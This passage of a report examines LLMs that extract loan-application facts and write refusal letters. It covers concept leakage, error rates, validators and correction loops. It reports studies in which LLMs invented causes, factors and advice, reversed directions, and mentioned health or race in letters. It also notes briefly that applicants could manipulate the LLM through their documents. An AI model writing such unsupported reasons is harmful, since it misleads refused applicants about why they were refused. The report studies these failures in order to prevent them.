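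The rating can also decide many cases by itself. With a pass mark of 200, an applicant whose other factors total 155 to 189 passes if the LLM answers "high" and fails if it answers "low". A lender can measure this influence by rerunning past applications with each of the other permitted answers and counting how many outcomes change. If many do, a European court could apply the reasoning of the SCHUFA ruling and treat the rating as the decision.

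McInerney and colleagues recognised the extreme case, in which a question only restates the task. For a model that predicts deaths in hospital, "Is the patient at risk of death?" would be very informative, but someone would still have to explain the answer. They recommend questions that a person can verify by looking at the record. To assess employment, a lender could ask for the contract type, the start and end dates, and the number of employers in the last three years, and let the scorecard weigh the answers. This would leave out anything else an experienced underwriter might notice, but the applicant could check every answer.

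### Concept leakage

A factor can also include information that its name doesn't describe, which researchers call *concept leakage*. Suppose the LLM rates employment stability after reading the whole application, including bank statements that show gambling. If it lowers the rating because of the gambling, the letter will give employment stability as the reason for points the applicant lost because of gambling. Such a letter would not meet the requirement in the commentary on Regulation B that the stated reasons accurately describe the factors scored.

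Most experiments on leakage use image classifiers called *concept bottleneck models*, which predict named concepts from a picture and then the final label from those concepts. Training adjusts the concept values to improve the final prediction, so the values can encode any useful information from the picture. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has to recognise men and encodes the name of a basketball team in its value for "young". High accuracy doesn't rule out leakage, because the model may still label most people's age correctly and the extra information helps it get the final answer right.

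That paper tests for leakage by starting with the concepts that should be least related to the label. It trains one simple classifier on their true values and another on the model's predicted values, then compares their F1 scores:

gap = F1(predicted values) − F1(true values)

If the predicted values work much better than the true ones, they must contain something extra.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two other tests. The first shuffles the concepts so that their values no longer describe the picture. A model that depends on what the concepts mean should then do no better than chance, which is 10% with ten classes. The second replaces the predicted concepts with the true ones. This should improve the final predictions or leave them unchanged, so a drop in accuracy suggests that the model was relying on something other than what the concepts mean. The paper's model passed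 both tests.

A lender could run the second of these tests on its own system. Staff would correct the LLM's answers by hand for a sample of past loans and run the scorecard again with the corrected answers. If the scorecard predicted default less accurately, the LLM's errors must have contained useful information that the factor names didn't describe.

But a low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much more information each predicted concept had about the label than the concept's true value did. The standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052, two more flexible designs scored 0.098 and 0.108, and an energy-based design scored only 0.002. The energy-based model scored so low because it predicted the label from the image, not from the concepts. If a lender used such a model, its factors would show little leakage but would also have little to do with the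 lender's decisions.

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists that energy-based approach among the proposed remedies. Others add unnamed concepts or a "side-channel" that lets the final step use the image directly, so the named concepts don't have to carry the extra information. These may help an image classifier, but they are poor remedies for lending because part of the decision would depend on factors the lender couldn't name. The survey also reports that training the concepts and the final task together caused significant leakage. An LLM that answers fixed questions avoids that problem if nobody trains it on loan outcomes, but one part of a file can still influence its answer about another.

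There is less evidence on text. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) generated 200 cover letters for a security job at Google. They built 18 attributes into the letters, such as years of experience and education, and made them nearly independent of one another. A feature that measured only education should therefore have almost no correlation with experience, and any such correlation counts as leakage.

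They compared two ways of finding and scoring features. In one, GPT-5.4 read the letters together and proposed the features, and a smaller model scored each letter. In the other, an LLM compared letters in pairs and named the differences, and a statistical model turned these comparisons into scores while correcting for the LLM's preference for whichever letter came first. The pairwise method recovered every attribute the researchers were looking for, and most of its features tracked only one attribute. The first method missed some attributes and mixed others together.

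A lender could run a similar test on invented applications by keeping the employer's letter the same, adding gambling payments to the bank statements and checking whether the LLM's answers about employment change. A simple way to prevent this kind of leakage is to show the LLM only the employer's letter when it answers those questions.

Strict yes-or-no answers also leave less room for leakage than decimals, but they can reduce accuracy. McInerney and colleagues compared yes-or-no answers with the probability that the LLM assigned to "yes". Using the probabilities raised the ROC-AUC by 0.02 to 0.09. Some of that gain may come from capturing uncertainty about unclear notes and some may come from leakage, but their experiment can't separate the two.

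### How errors accumulate

Even a small error rate affects many applications when the LLM fills in several fields. If each of ten fields is wrong 2% of the time, and the errors are independent, the share of applications with at least one error is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

With 30 fields, it would be about 45%. To bring it below 5% with ten fields, the lender would need an error rate of about 0.5% per field.

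Real errors are unlikely to be independent. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 LLMs with human annotators and found that the LLMs disagreed with people, and with one another, mostly on texts that also divided the people. In lending, errors would probably also cluster, in applications with unclear documents or unusual jobs. The average would still be one wrong field for every five applications, but fewer than 18% of applicants would be affected, and some would have several errors. If errors always occurred together, only 2% of applications would contain any.

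Many errors do not change the outcome. If the LLM reads 28 February 2029 as 28 March 2029, the applicant still gets 45 points. Lenders are also more likely to hear about errors that cause a refusal than errors that cause an approval, so complaints are a poor guide to the error rate.

If the lender fits the scorecard to the LLM's answers, errors in those answers can distort the scorecard itself. In McInerney and colleagues' readmission model, a form of heart disease was among the most important factors when the diagnoses came from the LLM, but not when they came from the recorded codes. The researchers suspected that the LLM had identified the disease wrongly.

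Changing the LLM can have a similar effect even if the scorecard stays the same. Suppose the old version classified delivery drivers as casual workers, and the provider's new version classifies them as self-employed. Drivers would then get the points that the lender had worked out for self-employed people when that group did not include drivers, and two drivers with identical documents could get different results a week apart.

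Overall accuracy may not reveal changes in an LLM's answers. To save computation, Benara and colleagues trained a much smaller model to imitate the LLM that answered their questions. The two gave the same yes-or-no answer 88.5% of the time, but the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity fell only from 0.114 to 0.111 because each prediction drew on many answers. This averaging doesn't help a loan applicant, since one changed answer can determine whether the loan is approved.

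Applicants also have some control over the documents they submit and could use them to manipulate the LLM's answers, so a lender should check important facts against an independent source.

### Safeguards when the LLM reads each application

In Handschuh and colleagues' "Sensor" pattern, software accepts a fact only if the LLM's supporting quotation appears in the document. This check is good at catching invented facts, but it would not have caught the mistake about the applicant with the extended contract, because the words "until 28 February 2027" do appear in her employer's letter. The quotation is still useful if a person reads it in context, since it shows them where to look.

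A fixed set of answers prevents the LLM from making up its own categories, but the set has to distinguish missing evidence from conflicting evidence. In Ludan and colleagues' example, "uncertain" and "not applicable" both become 0. A lender that copied this would treat an applicant who sent no payslip the same as one whose payslips contradicted each other. It should ask the first applicant for the missing payslip and the second about the contradiction.

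LLMs can share a mistake, which limits the benefit of asking several of them the same question. In *From Repetition to Recognition* (2026), two panels of LLM annotators looked for disinformation narratives in groups of texts. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The two panels scored 0.76 to 0.83 with each other, but only 0.53 to 0.64 with people. People agreed with one another no more than they agreed with the panels (0.50 to 0.58), so the task was partly a matter of opinion. Still, the result means two LLMs can agree on a reading that many people would reject.

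Disagreement between LLMs is more informative. In *When Models Disagree* (2026), four LLMs labelled public comments, quoted evidence for each label, and revised their labels after seeing one another's. The study proposes having people focus on the comments where the LLMs still differ. A lender could apply this to extracted facts by sending the disputed ones to staff, but it would also need to check a random sample of the facts on which the LLMs agreed.

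The applicant is often the best person to catch a misreading. Before scoring, the lender could ask her to check and correct the line "Your contract ends on 28 February 2027", and she would notice the mistake at once. This works well for copied facts but badly for ratings, since few people would know how to correct "employment stability: low". Applicants also have little reason to report errors in their favour.

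To guard against silent updates, a lender can pin the LLM to a dated version or run a copy it controls. Before switching versions, it can give both the same documents and compare their answers field by field. It should also store the answers, quotations, prompt and version in the decision record, so later replay audits can start from the values the scorecard received.

### Using an LLM to design the scorecard

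An LLM can instead help write the scoring rules and then take no part in individual decisions. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) describes AgentScore, a system that produces short medical checklists. The LLM, GPT-5 in the main experiments, receives a task description and summary statistics, but never individual patients' records. It proposes rules in a fixed format, such as a threshold on a blood test or a change over time.

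Ordinary code then tests each rule on patient data. To pass, a rule must separate patients with the outcome from those without it to a minimum standard, and must not flag nearly the same patients as a rule already accepted. Another LLM step rejects rules that make no medical sense, and a further one suggests combinations of rules. Code measures how well each combination predicts the outcome, keeps the best one and sets the threshold.

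One resulting checklist predicts death among people with cystic fibrosis. It gives one point for each of four conditions: a fall of at least 15% from the patient's best lung function in five years, current lung function at or below 50% of the expected level, current lung function at or below 30% of that level, and long courses of intravenous antibiotics. Two points mean high risk. A doctor can see that anyone with lung function at 28% of the expected level is automatically high-risk, and can question whether that makes sense.

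The researchers tested the method on eight prediction tasks from two large databases of hospital records.

| Method | What it produces | Mean ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | A sequence of questions | 0.73 |
| AutoScore | A points table | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression | A weighted sum | 0.72 |
| AgentScore | A checklist with one point per rule | 0.71 |
| FasterRisk | A short points table | 0.68 |
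| RiskSLIM | A short points table | 0.66 |
| Optimal Checklists | A checklist chosen from fixed features | 0.62 |
| LLM without the tests | Output from a single unconstrained LLM | 0.59 |

The tests matter more than the LLM's medical knowledge, since the score fell from 0.71 to 0.59 without the tests and their feedback. Three methods that use no LLM did slightly better than AgentScore, so its main advantage is a checklist that people can apply without a computer. In a survey of 18 clinicians, 67% preferred AgentScore's checklists overall, 6% preferred FasterRisk's and 28% had no preference. The researchers had told the clinicians to assume that both predicted equally well, and did not ask them to compare AgentScore with AutoScore.

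The method can only find rules that the LLM proposes. It also has no fairness constraints, so a lender using it would have to check separately whether a proposed rule was a proxy for something like race.

LLMs can also review an existing model. Additive models are well suited to this because an LLM can examine one curve at a time. In 2023, Lengerich and colleagues gave GPT-4 the curves of medical models as text and asked it to find effects that contradicted medical knowledge, explain them and suggest repairs. In a well-known example of such an effect, asthma seemed to lower the risk of death in a pneumonia model because hospitals had treated asthma patients more intensively, so more of them survived. In 2024, Bordt and colleagues extended the approach to describe datasets and answer questions about models.

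Both papers rely mainly on worked examples, so they don't establish how often the LLM's suggestions are right. GPT-4's training data may also have included famous cases like the asthma one. An odd effect can also be correct, as when a long credit history counted against an applicant in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation. An LLM would probably flag this effect as an error, and changing it would make the model less accurate. The lender therefore has to test each suggestion on its own data and have a person approve the change.

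A frozen model makes this kind of review practical. A lender that receives 100,000 applications a year and uses an LLM to extract ten fields from each has a million LLM answers to check. If the LLM only proposes ten rules, staff can read all ten, test them on past loans and fix them before the first decision. A bad rule that gets through will affect every applicant, which is worse than one misread document. But it is easier to find because it stays the same from case to case, and the lender can correct it once and rerun every affected application. The home-equity features could work this way too, since code can apply all ten. Anyone who knew credit reports would have questioned "illegal trade" on a first reading.

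## Language models that put the reasons into words

In the running example, the lender has refused an applicant who scored 155 against a pass mark of 200, and the language model must turn the table of points into a letter.

Ordinary code could also do this job by inserting "length of credit history" into a standard letter. It would never name the wrong factor, and Regulation B requires little more. An LLM is worth considering when the lender wants to explain a factor in plain language, answer follow-up questions, or combine the scorecard's reasons with a reviewer's. But in these tasks the LLM can also add things that aren't in the table.

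### What goes into the prompt

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, a November 2026 study from the University of Antwerp, includes its full prompt template. The prompt describes the data, states that the model did not use protected attributes such as sex and age, and explains what SHAP values are. It then lists every feature of the person's case next to the average or distribution among accepted people, along with the predicted risk and the cutoff. Next, it lists the three features with the largest SHAP values, in order. It ends by asking the LLM to explain the risk and the role of each of the three features, and to suggest what the person should do next, in at most 250 words and without SHAP numbers or technical details.

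A lender with a scorecard can follow the same outline with much less content. Suppose an applicant has a 14-month credit history and is using 72% of their card limit. The applicant loses the most points on these two factors, so the lender treats them as the principal reasons.

| Part of the prompt | Content for this applicant |
|---|---|
| Reasons, in order | 1. Length of credit history: 14 months, 30 points below the reference. 2. Card utilisation: 72%, 25 points below the reference |
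| Definitions | Length of credit history is the age of the oldest account. Card utilisation is the share of the card limit in use |
| Audience | The applicant, who may know nothing about credit scoring |
| Prohibited content | Other factors, causes, advice, forecasts, and any number that is not in the prompt |

This prompt leaves out most of the application, including the applicant's income, bank statements, age and sex, as well as any notes from staff who had no part in the decision. The LLM can still make something up, but it can't take a true fact from the rest of the file and present it as a reason. The Antwerp researchers argue that an LLM can't write a coherent account without the person's feature values. That is a fair argument for including the values of the factors in the letter, but not for sending the rest of the file.

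The Antwerp template ranks features by the size of their SHAP values, whether they helped or hurt the person. For this applicant, the same rule would put length of history first (30 points lost), utilisation second (25 lost) and recent inquiries third (15 gained), and would leave out payment history (10 lost). The LLM would then write a refusal letter from a list that included one of the applicant's strengths. A lender can avoid this by listing only the factors that lost points.

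### Six errors in one letter

A faithful sentence for this applicant would be "The main reason for our decision was the length of your credit history, which is 14 months, followed by your card utilisation, which is 72%." The table shows six possible errors. Two of them apply to a prompt that also contains the recent inquiries and the reference group's average length of credit history, which is six years.

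| Error | Sentence in the letter | What the decision record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped rank | "The main reason was your card utilisation." | Length of history cost 30 points and utilisation 25 |
| Reversed direction | "Lenders have requested your credit report too often." | The applicant earned 15 points more than the reference on this factor |
| Wrong value | "Your credit history is only six years long." | A history of 14 months |
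| Invented factor | "Your income is too low for this loan." | No row for income |
| Invented cause | "Your card use shows that you are struggling to pay your bills." | A utilisation of 72%, with nothing about why |
| Unsupported advice | "Bring your card use below 50% and we can approve you." | A total of 185 for utilisation between 20% and 50%, which is still a refusal |

Swapping the order of the two reasons does the least harm if the letter still gives both. The advice could do the most harm, because the applicant might spend months paying down a card to 45% and then be refused again. The invented cause is the hardest to catch, because nothing in the decision record confirms or contradicts it.

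### Copying a ranking and guessing one

The February 2026 credit study, *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested whether LLMs keep to a given feature ranking. The researchers trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model on 39,239 LendingClub loans with 24 features each. They picked 500 loans, ranked the features by their contributions to each model's prediction, and gave the rankings to GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They found one error in 3,000 outputs, where Claude changed "Number of Delinquencies in Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months".

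However, the researchers prompted the LLMs to copy the feature names in the order shown and return them as structured data, with no prose. A short program could do the same without errors. The outputs contained no directions, values, causes or advice, so most of the errors in the table above could not have occurred. The researchers also ran no tests with shuffled rankings or decoy features. They note that such tests would be most informative if the LLM also had the borrower's data, because it might then replace the given ranking with its own. In the running example, a lender could put payment history first in the prompt and add a factor that the scorecard doesn't use, then check whether the letter follows the altered list.

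The same study also tested the LLMs without the ranking. They received the borrower's 24 values, the predicted risk and the type of model, and had to name the four features that had contributed most to the prediction. The table shows the average share of the four that they got right. Random picks would get about 17% right.

| LLM | Logistic regression | With two examples | XGBoost | With two examples |
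|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 52% | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 42% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 18% | 10% | 20% |

Claude did much worse than chance on the logistic regression and got none of the four features right for 381 of the 500 loans. Its answers must have followed a consistent pattern of assumptions about credit that didn't match the regression. Two solved examples helped, but even the best combination missed nearly half of the main features.

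The logistic regression is easier to interpret than XGBoost, but without examples the LLMs were no better at guessing the reasons for its decisions. The LLMs were never given its coefficients. An interpretable model therefore makes the letter more faithful only if the lender gives the model's calculation to the LLM that writes the letter.

### Errors in complete letters

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens made the first measurements of full narratives in 2024, when they introduced their checks of rank, direction and value. They found that LLMs tended to "correct" surprising directions to the expected ones. The Antwerp study uses the same checks on a larger scale. Its researchers trained a random forest on each of four datasets, about German loans, Saudi employees, Portuguese school students and US law students. From each dataset, they took 100 people with an unfavourable prediction and had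 five LLMs write letters to them. The LLM Grok 4.20 then extracted the claims from each letter without seeing the correct answers, and code compared those claims with the SHAP values. The researchers checked 100 of the extractions by hand and found 94 completely correct.

For each letter, and separately for values, directions and ranks,

accuracy = number of features stated correctly / number of features for which the letter states anything

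An omission therefore doesn't lower the score. A letter that correctly gave only one of three values would score 100% for values, so the researchers measured coverage separately. The strongest LLMs mentioned nearly all of the top three features.

| LLM | Values | Directions | Ranks | Directions, German loans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 92.7% |
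| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 81.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 60.5% |

These rates are per feature, and each letter has three features. If the errors were independent, about 4% of Claude's letters and 64% of GPT-4o-mini's would reverse the direction of at least one feature. Real errors cluster, so the share of letters affected is probably lower.

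In 86% of the direction errors, the LLM presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. The researchers call this error a *plausible falsehood*. On the German loans, many of these errors involved values that sound bad but counted in the applicant's favour, such as having no checking account or a credit history labelled "critical". GPT-4o-mini never described these values correctly, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so in 80% to 94% of cases. The two small LLMs presented more than half of all favourable features as reasons for refusal, compared with 3% for Claude.

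For a third of the students, all three of the top features in the prompt favoured passing, so nothing in it could explain the bad outcome. Ministral 14B and Mistral Large wrongly presented some of these strengths as risks. For instance, they mentioned past "challenges" to students who had never failed a class. A lender that uses a scorecard and lists lost points always has something to report. A refused applicant's total is below the average of people who passed, so at least one factor must have earned fewer points than that group's average for the factor.

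A letter can score 100% for values, directions and ranks and still contain misleading or unsupported statements. The study prints one such letter, which Claude wrote to a German applicant who wanted a 48-month loan. According to the letter, a low balance "raised concerns about your ability to manage repayments". The decision came from a random forest, which doesn't have concerns, and nothing in the SHAP table explains why the balance mattered. The letter also describes the applicant's 70% risk as "well above the 25% threshold required for approval", although approval required a risk below 25%. It then recommends a loan of about 18 months as the most effective change, but the study doesn't report running the model on an 18-month loan.

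The prompt included a request for advice but no information to base it on. A lender can fix this by rerunning the scorecard with changed inputs and giving the LLM the results. In the running example, the lender could then add to the prompt that utilisation below 20%, with everything else unchanged, would have led to approval.

The invented cause also follows from the design. Researchers distinguish a *description*, which restates the contributions in prose, from a *narrative*, which connects them through cause and effect. People find narratives easier to understand, but a scorecard contains only points, so any cause in the letter has to come from somewhere else. A lender that wants to explain why a factor counted could write one approved sentence per factor and let the LLM use only those. The direct errors of rank, direction and value are easier to catch because software can compare the text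 with the table. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) does this and then sends corrections back to the writer.

### Differences between groups of applicants

An LLM that makes the same kind of mistake for everyone can still harm one group more than another. In the Saudi data, having one to five years of work experience was always favourable, but GPT-4o-mini called it unfavourable in 37 of 39 cases, with the rationale that longer experience meant more commitment. This much experience was more common among women (53%) than men (26%), so GPT-4o-mini got the direction of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

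To trace the cause of such differences, the researchers had the LLM write each letter under three conditions: with the person's real protected attributes, with none, and with one changed and everything else the same. Relabelling young employees as older hardly changed the accuracy of their letters (34% and 32%), so the cause was their work experience, not their stated age. Hiding protected attributes from the LLM can't fix this kind of error.

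A language model can also add errors to the reasons. When an employee's value for a feature didn't seem to support the bad outcome, GPT-4o-mini sometimes replaced it with the most common value among accepted employees. It told people with outside job offers that they had few. This happened in 6 of 38 cases when the prompt included protected attributes and in 20 of 38 when it didn't. The study doesn't explain the increase.

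Another reason the amount of explanation differed between groups was that Claude sometimes added a disclaimer to its law school letters saying that race and gender had played no role. It did this for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white applicants, and the rate for non-white applicants fell to 10% when the researchers relabelled them as white. The disclaimer was true, but it used up part of the 250 words. Claude's letters to non-white applicants mentioned 15% of the features outside the top three when it saw the applicants' race and 28% when it didn't.

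Other mentions of protected attributes were false. The student model never used health, and the prompt included this fact. GPT-4o-mini still mentioned health in 28% of its letters to students in poor health, and nearly half of those mentions presented it as affecting the outcome. Changing the label from good to bad health raised the rate of mentions from 2% to 44%. Health is an invented factor here, as defined in the table above, and citing it in a refusal letter could amount to a false admission of discrimination.

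To measure tone, the researchers counted words from a standard list of positive and negative terms:

tone = (positive words − negative words) / (positive words + negative words)

GPT-4.1's letters to girls scored 0.44 on average and its letters to boys 0.37. Relabelling the girls as boys lowered their score to 0.36, so the label caused the difference. In the German loan data, the score of GPT-4o-mini's letters to older applicants fell from 0.04 to −0.03 when the prompt gave their age as 25. These gaps are small. In a letter with 20 positive or negative words, replacing one positive word with a negative one changes the score by 0.1. The researchers did not test whether readers notice the gaps.

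After correcting for many comparisons, the study found 19 significant differences in faithfulness, 34 in coverage and 6 in tone. None of the faithfulness differences involved Claude or GPT-4.1. When the prompt also left out protected attributes, these two models showed no significant differences between groups on any measure. The study could have missed smaller differences because each dataset had only 100 people.

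Privacy is a stronger reason than price for using a small LLM, because a lender can run one on its own machines and keep applicants' data in-house. The short prompt described earlier would reduce the privacy problem of using an outside provider, which would receive two facts about the applicant and no name. The researchers worry that fairness becomes something a lender can buy, since the two most faithful LLMs were also the most expensive. But at the prices they list, a 250-word letter from Claude with a prompt of 2,000 tokens (words or word fragments) costs well under one cent.

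### Exact contributions and SHAP values

The accuracy rates above measure only how well the letter matches the SHAP table. The table itself approximates the random forest, so the letter is an approximation of an approximation, whereas a scorecard's contributions are exact.

This matters most when the LLM and the table disagree. Suppose the table shows that having no checking account helped an applicant, but the letter presents it as a weakness. With a scorecard, a person can look up the row and see that the letter is wrong. With a random forest, a person can see that the letter contradicts the table, but needs further tests to find out how the model itself treats having no checking account in cases like this one. SHAP values always add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, so a correct total doesn't confirm that it is divided correctly among the features.

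*NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical system in which both approximations are visible. The system predicts whether patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital, using records of about 13,700 intensive care stays. The best of its four models had a ROC-AUC of 0.77. A locally run LLM then writes an explanation from the SHAP values, the patient's measurements and notes, a medical terminology and a list of clinical thresholds.

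The SHAP values added up exactly to the model's output. But when the researchers made small random changes to the inputs, the average overlap between the new and original lists of top features was only 0.75, where 1 means identical lists. Some of the difference may reflect real changes in the model's behaviour. An LLM that copied the list perfectly could still give a patient's doctor different reasons after a trivial change in a measurement.

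The researchers generated the explanation 30 times, apparently for a single patient's stay, and measured how well it covered the model's *drivers*, the features with the largest SHAP values. The features mentioned in the text accounted for 94% of the total size of those values, but this measure is generous because it counts any mention. The score was 72% on a stricter measure, which counts a feature only if the text gives its name, value and direction correctly. The idea comes from Explingo, a 2024 system in which one LLM wrote narratives from SHAP values and another graded them.

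The 94% coverage figure also excludes 32 numbers that the model uses alongside named measurements. These numbers summarise the patient's diagnosis codes but have no individual meaning, and the researchers left them out because no sentence could describe them. A scorecard made up of named factors has no such inputs.

The LLM narrator had strict rules, and code had already written the passages on drivers and measurements it received. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that the narrator still added outside information. In some runs, a smaller LLM, Gemma 3 4B, stated that the patient was receiving two heart drugs when the data showed neither. They suggest that the smaller model may have been unable to handle the mix of notes, general knowledge and SHAP values. This is another reason for a lender to keep the prompt short.

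### A plausible rationale is easier to produce than an explanation

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also report "human-aligned" ratings, which came from another LLM, gpt-oss-20b, rather than from people. The model scored each text from 0 to 1 on four qualities. The narrative scored 0.81, and a plain-text version of the SHAP values scored 0.56.

| Quality | SHAP values as text | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
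| Faithfulness | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Plausibility | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Usefulness | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Help in making sense of the case | 0.27 | 0.79 |

Nearly all of the improvement is in how well the text reads and how useful it seems. The two were nearly equal in faithfulness. The narrative may well be better for a busy doctor, but the overall score of 0.81 mostly measures plausibility.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, a position paper from May 2026, provides a way to judge such results. It distinguishes a plausible rationale from an explanation and sets out the evidence needed to claim each. Readers' ratings of a text support only the claim that it is a good rationale. To support the claim that it explains the decision, a test has to rule out weaker systems that could have achieved the same result, such as one that knows only the outcome and writes suitable reasons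 for it.

The paper is about LLM explanations of human decisions, but a lender can apply the same test to its refusal letters. It would give one LLM each factor's contribution to the scorecard's result, and give another only the application and the decision to refuse it. If reviewers rated both letters equally highly, their ratings would be no evidence that the first letter accurately reported the scorecard's reasons. The 2026 credit study suggests that the second LLM would usually pick the wrong factors, though its letter could still be very convincing.

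To explain a scorecard refusal, an LLM only has to put a column of points into words without changing it, so a lender doesn't need an LLM with expertise in credit. That expertise might even be a drawback, because the plausible falsehoods in the Antwerp study came from LLMs that relied on general assumptions about credit and employment when these contradicted the table.

### PolicyEngine's benefit explanations

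PolicyEngine, which maintains open-source software for calculating taxes and benefits, already offers the public explanations of this kind. A household enters its details, and the software applies the rules of each programme. When the user clicks "Explain with AI", the system sends all the intermediate steps and rule parameters to Claude, which writes the explanation but never calculates an amount itself. *AI Enters the Picture*, a chapter of the online book *Society in Silico*, describes the principle as "deterministic backends with AI frontends".

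In one of the chapter's examples, a family of four in Connecticut with an income of $47,000 qualifies for $475 a year from WIC, a US food programme for young children and mothers. The explanation given is that the family has a child under five and an income below 185% of the federal poverty level. Both conditions come from the programme's rules, so the family can check them. In another example, a user has a marginal tax rate of 67%, so they lose 67 cents of each extra dollar they earn. The explanation breaks this down into 22 points of federal income tax, 6 of state tax, 7.65 of payroll tax, and 31 from the gradual withdrawal of two tax credits. These contributions are exact and add up to the total.

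These explanations are simpler than a refusal letter because the calculation needs no comparison group. A rule either applies or it doesn't, so nobody has to decide whether to compare the family with all families or only with those that just qualify. But a household can be in several programmes at once, each with its own thresholds, and the LLM has to describe how they interact. Society in Silico gives a reason for not letting the LLM work out the rules itself. With the full US tax code available, GPT-4 got 33% of 276 true-or-false tax questions wrong, and every error came from misreading the law rather than from arithmetic. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the problem doesn't arise if the LLM passes on the rule that the software applied.

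The feature's start date is unclear. *Society in Silico* dates the button to March 2023, but gives the same month for an earlier tool that only prepared prompts for users to paste into ChatGPT. In December 2024, PolicyEngine was still presenting the explanations to UK users as new. That year it also demonstrated them at a conference on benefits technology, and Digital Government Hub's *PolicyEngine at Policy2Code Demo Day at BenCon 2024* reports "promising results" without figures. PolicyEngine tests the explanations on known cases and publishes its prompts, but neither account includes an error rate.

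PolicyEngine's results are estimates, so a benefits office still makes the decision. A user who doubts an explanation can open the calculation behind it and follow each step. A refused borrower usually receives only the letter, so the lender alone can check its text against the points before sending it.

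## Checking the text against the decision record

A lender can keep errors out of its letters by limiting what the LLM can write or by checking what it has written. Tighter limits also reduce the amount of text the lender has to check.

| Safeguard | What the LLM writes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reason codes | Nothing | A badly worded code misleads everyone who receives it |
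| Templates with filled slots | At most a draft of the template, which staff approve | A slot takes its value from the wrong field |
| Free text that must pass a validator | The whole letter | The validator misses an error |
| Unrestricted text | The whole letter | Any error reaches the applicant |

A reason code is a standard phrase tied to one factor, such as "length of credit history". *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) describes the usual practice in US lending, where software scores how much each feature contributed to the prediction and lists the top few in the letter to the applicant. A template can add details from the record, as in "Your oldest account is [number] months old", where ordinary code fills in the number.

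In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) propose a method between a template and free text. The LLM writes its own sentences but puts references to data fields in place of values, which software then fills in. For the applicant with the 14-month history, the LLM would write "your card utilisation is [utilisation]" and the software would insert 72%. This prevents mistyped values, but the LLM could still pick the wrong field or wrongly call 72% "too low".

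### A validator, step by step

Suppose the LLM drafts this sentence for the same applicant: "The main reason for our decision was your card utilisation of 72%." A validator could handle it as follows.

1. Extract each claim as a factor, a direction, a value and a rank. Here these are card utilisation, against the applicant, 72% and first.
2. Compare each part with the decision record. The factor, direction and value match, but utilisation ranks second.
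3. Check that every principal reason appears. Length of credit history is missing.
4. Send the LLM specific corrections, in this case to put length of history first, with its value of 14 months. Then check the new draft from step 1.
5. After a fixed number of failures, discard the draft and send a template.

Step 3 is necessary because a letter can leave out a reason without saying anything false. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) links Regulation B's ban on such omissions to the purposes of the notice, which are to show applicants where they fell short and to keep lenders from choosing an innocuous reason to hide discrimination.

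Pratama and Tseng propose a shorter version with three checks: every factor in the text must be among those supplied, its direction must match, and the largest factor must appear. The explanation they audited fails all three. It reversed directions and gave the applicant's age as a reason, though age was not among the four factors supplied. It also omitted the loan amount, which equaled a full year of the applicant's income and contributed nearly three times as much as the next largest factor. A US lender would have to extend the third check to all the principal reasons.

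Comparing the stated reasons with the decision record requires no further LLM, which is why Pratama and Tseng say these checks need few resources. A list of permitted names would also have caught the one factor that Claude misnamed in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*. But before a free-text letter can be compared, something has to identify which factor each sentence refers to and whether the sentence presents it as good or bad. In practice that is usually another LLM, which can misread the letter.

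### How well correction loops work

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, a March 2026 study, measured the effect of sending corrections back. It used 100 explanations of a random forest's predictions on five datasets, including one on German loans. Each explanation covered the four features with the largest SHAP values. An older DeepSeek model had written four batches of explanations, and the researchers picked the worst batch to leave room for improvement. In that batch, 31 explanations had at least one error in a feature's rank, direction or value.

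The evaluator carries out steps 1 and 2 above, using an LLM for the extraction and the SHAP table as the record. In the simplest design, the narrator receives only a list of the features with errors and the kind of error in each. A critic can add the correction, such as which sentence to move or which direction to reverse. Code writes these instructions, and in one version an LLM then condenses them. Some designs also include a coherence agent, an LLM that suggests ways to improve the text's flow. The table shows how many of the 100 explanations still had errors after two rounds of revision.

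| Design | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Mistral Medium 3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator only | 3 | 6 | 14 | 21 | 23 |
| With rule-based critic | 8 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| With LLM critic | 9 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| With rule-based critic and coherence agent | 25 | 24 | 24 | 41 | 35 |
| With LLM critic and coherence agent | 28 | 25 | 21 | 47 | 28 |

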